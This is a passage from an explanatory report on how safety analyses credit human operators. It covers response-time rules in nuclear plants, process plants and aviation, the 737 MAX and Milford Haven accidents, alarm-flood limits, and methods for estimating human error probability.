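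According to GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of standards, the times in the standard are minimums that a plant's design must provide before a safety analysis can credit the operators, and are not a basis for setting response times in procedures or training. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a guide for the agency's reviewers, accepts the standard's way of dividing a task into parts but warns that the times may be wrong for digital control rooms, because the tests behind them used analog controls.

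The American Nuclear Society reaffirmed the current edition of its standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (ANSI/ANS-58.8-2019), in October 2024. The standard gives criteria and methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time limits on manual actions.

### Feasible and reliable actions after a fire

The NRC developed its most detailed method for fires. A fire at a nuclear plant can damage cables and make valves open or close without a command. Many US plants rely on operators to go to the equipment and work it by hand to keep the reactor safely shut down. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) calls such an action *feasible* if the plant has shown that someone can complete it in the time available, and *reliable* if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high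 success rate, under somewhat varying conditions.

One success in three attempts is enough to show that an action is feasible, but a crew with that record would have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.67, far above the 0.1 usually credited. A single successful drill therefore cannot justify that credit.

To show that an action is feasible, the plant has a randomly chosen crew carry it out under conditions as realistic as safety allows, and times every step from the first sign of fire. The plant must not limit the choice to recently trained crews or gather the tools in advance. If a fire could disable equipment at any moment, the analyst must assume it does so at the moment that leaves the operators the least time.

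Even a careful demonstration leaves out much of what could slow people down in a real fire. A door may be locked, a valve wheel may be stiff, or the person who has to do the job may be at the other end of the plant. There may be smoke, noise and water on the floor, and some people work more slowly than others in breathing apparatus. The NRC therefore regards the action as reliable only if people have extra time beyond what the demonstration took.

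The agency had looked for data on how much extra time to require and found none that it could use directly. It considered the data behind ANSI/ANS-58.8 too limited and too general for this purpose. In 2004 it instead asked six experts to estimate the delays in several hypothetical fires. In one, a fire threatened a cooling system, and two operators had to go to different rooms to disconnect power from valves and pumps and close a valve by hand. The scenario assumed this took 24 minutes in a demonstration, and the experts estimated 28 to 46 minutes in a real fire. In a harder version, the fire had already closed three valves that the operators needed open. The demonstration time was 32 minutes, and the experts' estimates for a real fire ranged from 43 to 60 minutes.

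The panel concluded that the time available for an action should be at least twice the time it takes in a demonstration, so an action demonstrated in 24 minutes would need at least 48. The NRC offers this factor as an illustration and does not require it. The factor is based on expert judgement about imaginary fires, which is weaker evidence than measurements would be.

Doubling a guess would be even less safe. In one case the NRC describes, the estimate for getting an emergency injection system running was 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90. Doubling the estimate would still have left the operators nearly half an hour short.

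For credited manual actions more generally, the NRC accepts a margin equal to the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible error. Suppose a response takes 12 minutes and the worst error is starting the wrong pump, which takes 7 minutes to notice and correct. The time available would then have to be more than 19 minutes. If the difference between the time available and the time required is less than about 30 minutes, NRC staff review the case more closely and expect the plant to check its estimates by at least two methods.

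At an operating plant, every crew must then perform the action on a simulator. Each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available, so a fast crew cannot make up for a slow one. If the crews cannot meet this requirement, the NRC says the plant should consider automation.

### Shorter limits in the process industry

Chemical plants and fuel depots often work with much shorter times. Their engineers start from the *process safety time*, which is the time from a dangerous deviation to the harm if nobody intervenes. The *maximum allowable response time* is the time from the alarm point to the last moment when action still helps. Within this time, the operator must diagnose the problem, make the necessary changes and get out of harm's way, according to *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017).

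Bridges's consultancy usually wants the allowable response time to be at most half the process safety time. The other half is a reserve for a late alarm, a slow reaction by the process or an error in the calculation. The allowable response time should also exceed 5 minutes if the operator can respond entirely from the control room, and 10 minutes if the work is out in the plant. Together, these guidelines imply a process safety time of more than 10 minutes for control-room responses and more than 20 minutes for responses in the plant.

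The runaway reactor in Omega 20 would fail this test, because half of the operator's ten minutes is only five. Omega 20, which has no fixed minimum time, still allowed a factor of 10.

The process industry can accept shorter times partly because much of the diagnosis is done in advance. Bridges wants a troubleshooting guide for each credited alarm, covering any immediate action, how to tell whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Operators should practise until they can respond without the guide, which may mean one drill per operator per alarm every year. Power reactors are harder to plan for in this way. ONR justifies their longer period by citing their complexity and the range of faults that can be difficult to diagnose.

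### The same fault under both approaches

Suppose a cooling pump fails at minute 0 and an alarm sounds at minute 1. The operators need 10 minutes to diagnose the problem and 6 to start a backup pump. Without intervention, harm occurs at minute 40. The backup takes 5 minutes to have an effect, so it must be running by minute 35.

A process company that follows the advice to use no more than half the process safety time sets a limit of 20 minutes. To be cautious, it counts from the pump failure rather than from the alarm. The operators finish at minute 17, so the response passes:

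1 + 10 + 6 = 17

Under the nuclear rule, the operators are ready at minute 11, but the analysis may not count on them until 30 minutes after the alarm. They then finish at minute 37, two minutes after the last useful moment, so the response fails:

1 + 30 + 6 = 37

The operators do the same thing in both calculations. The results differ because the process company accepts the estimate of 10 minutes for diagnosis, while the nuclear rule replaces it with 30. The fire panel's factor of two would give a third result. If the operators took 16 minutes in a demonstration, they would need to have 32 minutes available after the alarm. They have 34, so they would pass by 2 minutes.

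Which result is more sensible depends on how good the estimate is. The nuclear rule is probably too strict if the alarm can mean only one thing and the crew has rehearsed the response, but the 10 minutes may be far too short if several faults could set off the same alarm. The operators can take up to 18 minutes longer than expected before it is too late, but the emergency injection system took an hour longer than estimated.

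The rule also affects which improvements are worth making. Better displays might cut the diagnosis from 10 minutes to 5, but the nuclear result would stay the same because the analysis would still credit no action before minute 31. Cutting the action from 6 minutes to 3 would help because the operators would finish at minute 34. The designer could also start the backup pump automatically, or add enough cooling water to move the last useful moment beyond minute 37.

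### Why plenty of time is not enough

ONR tells its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on how well operators perform, and may not be the most important. Task difficulty, displays and controls, procedures, training and the working environment also matter. The IAEA guide similarly lets an analysis count on correct actions only if these conditions make them possible.

If the operators in the pump example had five hours, their response would easily pass both time tests, but they could still fail to act. If the alarm shared a power supply with the failed pump, they might never learn of the failure, and the extra hours would be useless, as they were at Buncefield. Or they might believe that the backup pump was already running and see no reason to act.

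Extra time helps most when people would do the right thing but do it slowly. It also gives them a chance to notice and correct a mistake, if something reveals it. Without that clue, operators who have misunderstood the problem may spend the extra time making it worse. Therefore, even when there is enough time for manual action, the IAEA requires an assessment of whether operators could make an accident worse by misdiagnosing it or using equipment incorrectly.

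## What the person must be told

Even a person with plenty of time can fail for lack of information, like the pump operators who never learn that the pump has stopped. An analyst who wants credit for an operator's response therefore has to check that the operator will notice the signal, can tell it apart from other signals, and knows which action it calls for. The analyst also has to check that the operator can see afterward whether the action worked.

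The US rule on cockpit alerts in large aircraft covers most of what the person must be told. As quoted in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the rule requires alerts to let the crew identify the problem and decide what to do. The crew must be able to easily detect and understand the alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appear together.

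The person must also be told whether the action worked, which is easy to forget. Suppose the screen at the fuel depot changes to "valve closed" as soon as the operator clicks a button. The screen would look the same if the valve had jammed halfway, because it shows only that the computer sent the command. A sensor on the valve itself, or a tank level that stops rising, is much better evidence.

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show what can happen when a company counts on a crew's response without checking everything the crew will see, hear and feel.

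### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737. In some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

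Boeing classified a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which meant that it might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. The two more severe classes were "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how reliable the equipment has to be. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. The usual limit for a major failure is about one in 100,000 hours.

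The "major" class rested on four assumptions about pilots, which Boeing used for all its models and which were consistent with FAA guidance at the time:

- Pilots would readily recognise a movement they had not commanded, and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by trimming, which means adjusting the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without steady pressure on the controls.
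- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing concluded that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls or the change in flight path. It expected that if the nose-down movement continued, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and carry out the procedure for it. In that procedure, pilots hold the control column firmly, switch off the autopilot, flip two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and trim by hand.

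Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing wanted to test the response to this movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS, such as a bad angle-of-attack reading. The tests therefore left out all the other alerts that such a reading would produce. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator, and its hazard class stayed the same.

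### What the three crews did

On three flights, two of which crashed, MCAS activated because the left angle-of-attack sensor gave a false reading, much higher than the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft took off. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's, which triggered alerts that they disagreed. MCAS pushed the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps.

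The first crew flew a Lion Air aircraft on the flight before it crashed. The pilots countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, then moved them back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. He turned the motor off again. The crew went through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and trimmed by hand until they landed, with the stick shaker still going.

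On 29 October 2018 a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. The pilots used the electric trim to counter the first nose-down movements, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots responded each time but did not fully correct the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

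The third crew took off from Addis Ababa in an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft on 10 March 2019. The left sensor read 74.5°, 59.2° more than the right one. The captain only partly corrected the first nose-down movement and fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the motor was connected again. MCAS pushed the nose down five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

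Boeing had expected crews to perform the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first nose-down movement, but none of the three crews did. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but they are strong evidence against Boeing's assumption that it could take the immediate response for granted.

### How one fault caused the danger and confused the crew

The bad sensor reading that activated MCAS and created the danger also set off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts, which made the danger harder to understand. The pilots had plenty of signals, but many suggested a problem somewhere other than the stabiliser. The disagreeing instruments had their own checklists, and the stick shaker warned of a stall, which pilots normally avoid by lowering the nose.

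The stabiliser's movement was ambiguous. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a *continuous* movement as a runaway, but MCAS stopped after about ten seconds and started again after each correction. The electric trim also gave misleading feedback, because each correction seemed to work until the problem came back five seconds later. The first Lion Air captain got clearer feedback when he reconnected the motor and the problem returned, which showed that the cutout switches had been controlling it.

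An independence check that covered only the hardware could miss this weakness, because the cutout switches did not depend on the faulty sensor and could still disconnect the motor. The fault weakened the human barrier through the information the pilots received. For each possible cause, an analyst therefore has to list every alert and sensation it would produce and ask what the crew would do when faced with all of them.

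The stuck gauge that caused the overflow at Buncefield also kept the alarms silent, while the bad sensor that caused the danger on the 737 MAX also produced too many alerts. The NTSB saw a similarity between the 737 MAX and Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators found that the stream of failure messages did not help that crew diagnose the blockage quickly or find the right procedure.

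On 7 November 2018, after the Lion Air crash and four months before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a bad angle-of-attack reading and included an instruction to keep the trim motor's switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. A better description can help pilots choose the right action, but it does not silence false alerts or restore electric trim once they have cut out the motor.

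### What investigators and Congress asked for

In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. One called for the FAA to make Boeing reconsider every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, this time considering all the alerts that might appear. Boeing should then change the design, procedures or training where necessary. Another extended the same requirement to all other large aircraft types certified in the US. The NTSB also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators of the problem.

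Two recommendations were for the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then to make those methods part of certification. The other two were to set design standards for tools that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first, and then to require such tools to be installed.

The NTSB cited a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that had already found the available methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a review by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), found that there was still no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews in hazard assessments. In August 2024, the FAA (2024) described research on cockpit alerts that was meant to inform new guidance and standards.

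The US Congress addressed the same concern in section 119 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020. The section ordered an expert review of what the FAA and manufacturers assume about pilots. The review had to cover the time pilots need to respond, failures that trigger several, possibly conflicting warnings, and differences in pilots' competence and training around the world.

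Section 119 also requires a manufacturer applying for a new or amended type certificate (the approval of an aircraft's design) to show that it has used realistic pilot response times. According to the text on the US government site GovInfo, these times must be based on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and must take into account what human factors experts generally accept. The requirement covers airliners with 30 or more seats and their cargo versions. It applies only after the FAA has issued certain regulations under the same section.

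This addresses response time more directly than it addresses confusion. A manufacturer could accurately measure how long pilots take to respond to a moving stabiliser and still get the wrong answer if the test leaves out the stick shaker and the other alerts.

### When the FAA allows credit for crew action

In August 2024, the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance on safety assessments with advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B. Paragraph 8.2 allows credit for a crew's response if the crew can overcome the failure without neglecting other safety tasks and without exceptional skill or strength. The manufacturer must consider the information the crew receives, the complexity of the action and the time pilots take to respond. Any credit must also be consistent with service experience and the results of acceptable human factors evaluations, and the flight manual must describe the action.

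Elsewhere the circular tells manufacturers to check three things before relying on a crew:

1. The system really gives the indication. Its sensors and logic must detect the problem whatever the cause, phase of flight or operating conditions.
2. The crew will recognise the indication.
3. There is a reasonable expectation that the crew will complete the action correctly and in time.

Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists should make these checks together. In complex situations they may have to confirm their judgement in a simulator or in flight. If the response fails the checks, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

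The FAA wants indications to be timely, obvious, clear and unambiguous. A warning that needs immediate action must also come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent a catastrophe. The manufacturer must treat a missing warning as a failure in its own right and classify it as at least "major" unless it can justify a lower class. If a fault would be catastrophic when the crew does not know about it, the fault and a failed warning must be expected to occur together no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

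Because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error, the analyst may treat the corrective action as done if the response passes the three checks. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), this is equivalent to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0, whereas a process company would normally use 0.1. The quality of the checks therefore matters even more in aviation, because the calculation makes no allowance for crew error.

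The circular provides some protection against overconfidence, because manufacturers must also consider what happens if the crew acts late or does nothing, and they may not substitute crew action for appropriate system design. For MCAS, considering late action would have drawn attention to the risk of a crash. But the circular is voluntary guidance and leaves room for judgement about what counts as "reasonable" or as an excessive workload. A company that overlooks some of the alerts could still convince itself that responding is easy.

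### Which pilots should take the tests

The result of a simulator test also depends on who is flying. A test pilot who helped design a system knows what its failures look like, but an airline pilot may be seeing one for the first time. A committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process after the crashes recommended testing scenarios with multiple failures, with trained pilots like those who will fly the aircraft.

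GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (December 2025) turns this into practical advice. Certification tests should use three to five crews, and more than three if the design is especially new, complex or integrated with other systems. Some pilots should have little more than the minimum flight hours for the aircraft, and others more than 3,000. The group should include captains and first officers and, where practical, people from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds. GAMA regards working airline pilots as the most representative, but also accepts company pilots with airline experience if the authority agrees. It excludes development test pilots who worked on the design or helped prepare the scenarios.

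Training before the test must not reveal the failure. If instructors dwell on one alert, the pilots will expect it. The runaway reactor scenario in Omega 20 had the same problem, because the trainers announced the runaway that operators were supposed to detect.

GAMA nevertheless wants participants to receive enough training to rule out ignorance as the cause of any difficulty. This makes sense for finding faults in the design, but it is less reassuring for predicting what happens in service, where some crews will have last trained months earlier. The manufacturer should therefore show that ordinary training covers whatever the test pilots learned.

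Testing a handful of crews can expose a serious design problem but cannot show that failures are rare. If one crew in ten would respond wrongly, all five crews in a test would still succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so five successes are weak evidence that crews will always respond correctly.

### The alarms at Milford Haven

Process plants face the same problem on a larger scale, because a control room may have thousands of alarms. In an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than the operators can deal with them. The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994.

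An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning. In the unit that later exploded, a valve that let liquid out of a distillation column was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Chemical Processing's *Lessons Learned From 1994 Texaco Refinery Explosion* reports that the operators believed liquid could still flow onward and did not realise they were pumping into a closed vessel. The pressure rose too high, and the unit exploded about five hours after the storm first upset the plant, injuring 26 people.

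Like the sensor on the 737 MAX, the valve created a danger while the operators received false information about it. They could have found the contradiction by comparing flows and levels across the unit, but according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, their screens did not give them the overview they needed. HSE also found that the large number of alarms made the operators respond less effectively, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

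In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the control room received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Even if two operators had shared them equally, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, understand it and decide what to do.

### How many alarms a person can handle

Two widely used documents give limits. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body based in Britain. It distinguishes between steady operation and the first ten minutes after a major upset:

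| Situation | Alarms | Assessment in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Steady operation | 1 in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Steady operation | 1 in 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| Steady operation | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after an upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
| First 10 minutes after an upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
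| First 10 minutes after an upset | Over 100 | Definitely excessive |

ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, gives similar figures for each operator's position. About one alarm every ten minutes (roughly 150 a day) is acceptable, and about two (roughly 300 a day) is the most an operator can manage over long periods. A flood begins when an operator receives 10 or more alarms in ten minutes and ends when the number drops below 5. Plants should spend less than 1% of the time in floods. The rate at Milford Haven was about 257 alarms in ten minutes, some 25 times the threshold for a flood.

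Averages can hide a burst of alarms. Suppose an operator receives 144 alarms in a day, 100 of them within ten minutes. The daily total is acceptable, and ten minutes is only 0.7% of a day, so the plant meets both targets. Yet the operator can hardly use the alarm system during those ten minutes. ISA-18.2 therefore also recommends at most 10 alarms in any ten-minute period.

Meeting these limits does not guarantee a good response. The limits are based largely on practical experience and barely account for how hard each alarm is to deal with. EEMUA itself warns that even fewer than 10 alarms after an upset may be difficult to handle if several require complicated action.

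### Why a good alarm may deserve no credit in a flood

The operator at the invented fuel depot has 26 minutes to start closing the valve and normally needs 12, only 1 of them to notice the alarm. Now suppose that a brief power failure sets off 60 alarms at once and also leaves the tank's inlet valve open. If the operator needs 20 seconds to assess each alarm and comes to the tank alarm last, it takes 20 minutes to notice it instead of 1. With the other 11 minutes of the response, the total is too long:

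20 + 11 = 31 minutes

The alarm, operator and valve are the same as before, and all work. An analyst cannot count on the operator happening to reach the tank alarm early enough to succeed.

Credit for the tank alarm should depend on how often an alarm flood is under way when the tank alarm sounds. The disturbance that starts the overfill may also start the flood, so the two can coincide far more often than chance would suggest. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the alarm just because floods take up less than 1% of the year.

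The LOPA formula can handle this with a separate PFD for each initiating event. Suppose that 0.08 of the depot's 0.1 overfills a year begin with an isolated fault, and 0.02 with a power failure that causes a flood. The analyst gives the operator a PFD of 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second, while the automatic trip keeps its PFD of 0.01:

(0.08 × 0.1 × 0.01) + (0.02 × 1 × 0.01) = 0.00028 accidents per year

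This is almost three times the original estimate of 0.0001. Power failures start a fifth of the overfills but account for about 70% of the calculated accidents.

A company can try to regain the credit by making the alarm stand out, with a separate panel, its own sound and the highest priority. But top priority helps only if few alarms have it. ISA-18.2 suggests reserving it for about 5% of alarms. If 5% of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had been top priority, the operators would still have faced about 14 urgent alarms in 11 minutes, enough to count as an alarm flood on their own.

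Designers can also suppress alarms that only report the consequences of a known fault. The FAA similarly lets aircraft systems hold back alerts during take-off if reacting to them would be more dangerous than not knowing. But the software may mistake a second, unrelated fault for a consequence of the first and hide it.

A drill with a single alarm cannot show whether these measures work. To claim credit for the operators' response to events that set off many alarms at once, the company has to run the drill with all of those alarms and check whether operators still find the right one and close the valve in time.

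## Estimating and testing how often people fail

In a LOPA, an analyst who credits an operator with answering an alarm needs to know how likely the operator is to fail. This *human error probability* is the operator's share of the barrier's PFD. The analyst can estimate it with *human reliability analysis*, a family of methods for predicting how often people fail at a task from its difficulty, the time available and the working conditions. The analyst can also test people and count the failures, but this is much slower because proving a low failure rate takes more tests than most plants ever run.

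### From Swain's handbook to SPAR-H

Many later methods build on Alan Swain's work. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst using THERP divides a task into small steps, looks up an error rate for each, and adjusts the rates for stress and other conditions.

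Diagnosis is hard to divide into steps, so Swain tied its success to the time available. Bridges and colleagues cite his estimates for nuclear control rooms, which give a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99% within 40. They use these figures to set a standard decision time of 10 minutes for alarms in complex process units. They allow 5 minutes where little diagnosis is needed, and give no credit where the operator would have to diagnose a new kind of fault.

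If the chance of a wrong diagnosis is 10%, a PFD of 0.1 leaves no allowance for missing the alarm or operating the wrong valve. Bridges and colleagues reply that the decision normally takes less than a minute for the alarms companies credit in LOPA. That is plausible if the company has worked out the response in advance, but in that case Swain's figures are for a much harder task than the one being analyzed.

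SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis, is a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005. The analyst starts with a base rate of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, then multiplies it by a factor for each of eight conditions:

$$P = P_{\text{base}} \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_8$$

The conditions are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. A normal condition has a factor of 1. High stress doubles the failure rate, and extreme stress multiplies it by 5. Barely enough time, little training, or a poor display each multiply it by 10, while an obvious diagnosis divides it by 10.

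Suppose the operator at the invented fuel depot is under high stress (multiplier 2) and has a moderately complex diagnosis to make (multiplier 2). The diagnosis then fails with a probability of 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04. If stress also doubles the action's probability of failure to 0.002, the total is about 0.042.

Several bad conditions together could push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, in which M is the product of all the factors:

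$$P = \frac{P_{\text{base}} \times M}{P_{\text{base}} \times (M - 1) + 1}$$

If the depot operator also has a poor display (10), M is 40. Simple multiplication gives 0.4 for the diagnosis, and the correction reduces it to about 0.29. Under the NRC's guide for its own analysts, they then adjust the result for dependence on earlier errors and apply a minimum value.

### A quick formula for process plants

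Bridges's consultancy, the Process Improvement Institute, adapted SPAR-H for alarms in the process industry. Its formula starts from 0.0008, which the consultants regard as the lowest possible human error rate, and adds a factor for practice:

$$\mathrm{PFD} = 0.0008 \times \left[\left(\frac{250}{n}\right)^{0.6} + 0.4\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^2\right] \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots$$

Here n is how many times a year an operator practises the response, counting both drills and real alarms. The second term in the brackets is negligible unless n reaches the hundreds. The operator gets no credit if the result is above 0.1, and credit for only a factor of 10 if it is lower, however low it is.

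With one practice a year and every condition normal, the bracket is about 27.5 and the PFD is about 0.022. Now suppose that the operator works slightly long days (a factor of 2) and has to coordinate the response with someone else at a site that has no standard for spoken messages (a factor of 3). Bridges and colleagues describe both conditions as normal in the process industry. The PFD rises sixfold to about 0.13, so the operator no longer qualifies. More practice can make up for this:

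| Practices a year | PFD, all conditions normal | PFD with fatigue and no communication standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.13 (no credit) |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| 12 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

The analyst's judgement can change the verdict just as easily. Under the formula, the analyst multiplies the estimate by a factor between 0.5 and 0.1 if the operator has more than 20 minutes and more than twice the expected time. The depot operator needs 12 minutes and has 26, so an analyst could lower the estimate from 0.13 to anywhere between 0.066 and 0.013, and grant the credit without running any more drills.

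The factors for bad procedures are larger still. Bridges and colleagues assign a factor of 20 to procedures that are at most 75% accurate, and describe this too as normal for the industry. Combined with the fatigue and communication factors, it gives an impossible "probability" of about 2.6 for an operator who practises once a year, because the formula has no equivalent of SPAR-H's correction. The result still leads to the right decision to refuse credit, but it shows that the formula's output is a score for sorting good conditions from bad ones and should not go into a LOPA as a measured failure rate. The consultants also judge that people at their best fail on about one critical alarm in ten, which is several times the 0.022 from their formula.

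Other companies have similar tools. Stack and Delanoy (2010), in *Evaluating Human Response to an Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, describe one that a safety team can use to check in about 15 minutes whether a PFD of 0.1 is justified. It does not cover larger credits. Bridges and colleagues let a company skip the calculation and use 0.1 if the operator has at least 15 minutes and explicit instructions, acts alone, and can see whether the action is working. Their calculation takes about as long as a drill, so they generally recommend the drill.

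### Predictions against real crews

The largest test of these methods took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* reports that 14 crews of licensed reactor operators faced simulated accidents. Without seeing the results, 13 teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how often the crews would fail.

In one accident scenario, a tube broke inside a steam generator, the vessel in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. The crew had to find the damaged generator and isolate it. In the harder version, the radiation readings that would have helped reveal the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews failed to do this. One team of analysts had predicted a failure rate of 0.02.

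In another accident, the steam generators lost their water supply. Before they boiled dry, the crew had to switch to "bleed and feed", an emergency method that lets hot water out of the reactor's cooling circuit and pumps cold water in. The procedure told crews to start when two of the three level gauges fell below 12%. In the harder version, two gauges read falsely high, so this could not happen. Of the ten crews with usable results, seven missed the deadline. Two of the other three started in time only because the reactor pressure was high. Only one crew worked out that the gauges were wrong.

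Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Some had assumed that once a crew opened the right emergency procedure, it would not need to diagnose anything further. But crews had to keep interpreting the situation while following the procedure, and they did so in different ways. When they had to lower the reactor pressure, crews took about six minutes on average. One crew spent five minutes in a meeting about a fault in one pump, took more than 16 minutes in total, and ran out of time.

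The teams' predictions also differed from each other. Even with the highest and lowest predictions for each task excluded, they typically differed by a factor of about 10 in the feedwater accident and up to 100 in the tube accident. As a group, the teams ranked the tasks roughly in the right order, which suggests that the methods are better for identifying which tasks are harder than for estimating how hard they are. No method consistently gave higher estimates of failure than the others, so a regulator cannot treat any one method's estimates as a safe upper limit.

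This comparison could not separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, gave most methods to two teams each. The nine teams visited an American plant and interviewed its staff, then predicted how four crews would perform on the plant's simulator. For most tasks, estimates from teams using the same method differed by a factor of about 10 or less. SPAR-H was the least consistent of the four methods compared this way.

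All four crews failed the hardest task, which many teams had again underestimated. The teams agreed on which task was easiest, but their estimates of its failure rate varied widely. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that the field has no agreed failure rate for ordinary good conditions.

Much of the disagreement came from judgments the methods leave to the analyst, such as how long a step takes, how bad a condition is, and whether the crew would notice and correct a mistake. Some teams relied heavily on what the plant's trainers told them, which sometimes made their predictions worse. Studying the accident more closely usually improved a team's understanding of it but did not always improve the estimate, because the team still had to turn that understanding into a multiplier.

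A tenfold disagreement is as large as the whole credit that LOPA normally gives an operator. If one analyst puts the depot operator's PFD at 0.03 and another at 0.3, they will calculate accident frequencies of 0.00003 and 0.0003 a year. The company's target of 0.0001 lies between them, so whether the depot meets it depends on the analyst.

### The NRC's newer method

According to *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021), the NRC's commissioners asked in 2006 for a single method of estimating how often people fail, or for guidance on which method to use when. The NRC acknowledges that many older methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to make its decisions less reliable.

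The agency responded with a family of methods called IDHEAS. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for control-room crews. The analyst draws the path the crew should take through its procedures and marks the points where the crew could go wrong. For each point, the analyst chooses from a list of specific failures, such as dismissing important data, ending the search for data too early or misreading a step. The analyst then estimates the probability of each failure by answering questions about the conditions in a decision tree for that failure.

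This approach makes analysts consider what the crew has to work out while following a procedure, which analysis teams in the simulator studies often left out. It also leaves analysts fewer choices, since one of its aims was to reduce disagreement between them. But they could agree on probabilities that are wrong, because those in the 2017 version came from a panel of experts who could have shared the same optimism about difficult tasks.

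A more general version, IDHEAS-ECA, covers work outside the control room as well. The NRC divides the human task in this version into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, and supplies software that calculates the failure probability. The calculation treats running out of time separately from making a mistake:

$$P = 1 - (1 - P_t)(1 - P_c)$$

$P_t$ is the chance that the response takes longer than the time available, and $P_c$ is the chance that people fail even with enough time. If $P_t$ is 0.05 and $P_c$ is 0.03, the total chance of failure is about 0.08. This total depends on the size of the time margin, whereas the tests in the earlier section on time give only a pass or a fail.

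### What a second checker adds

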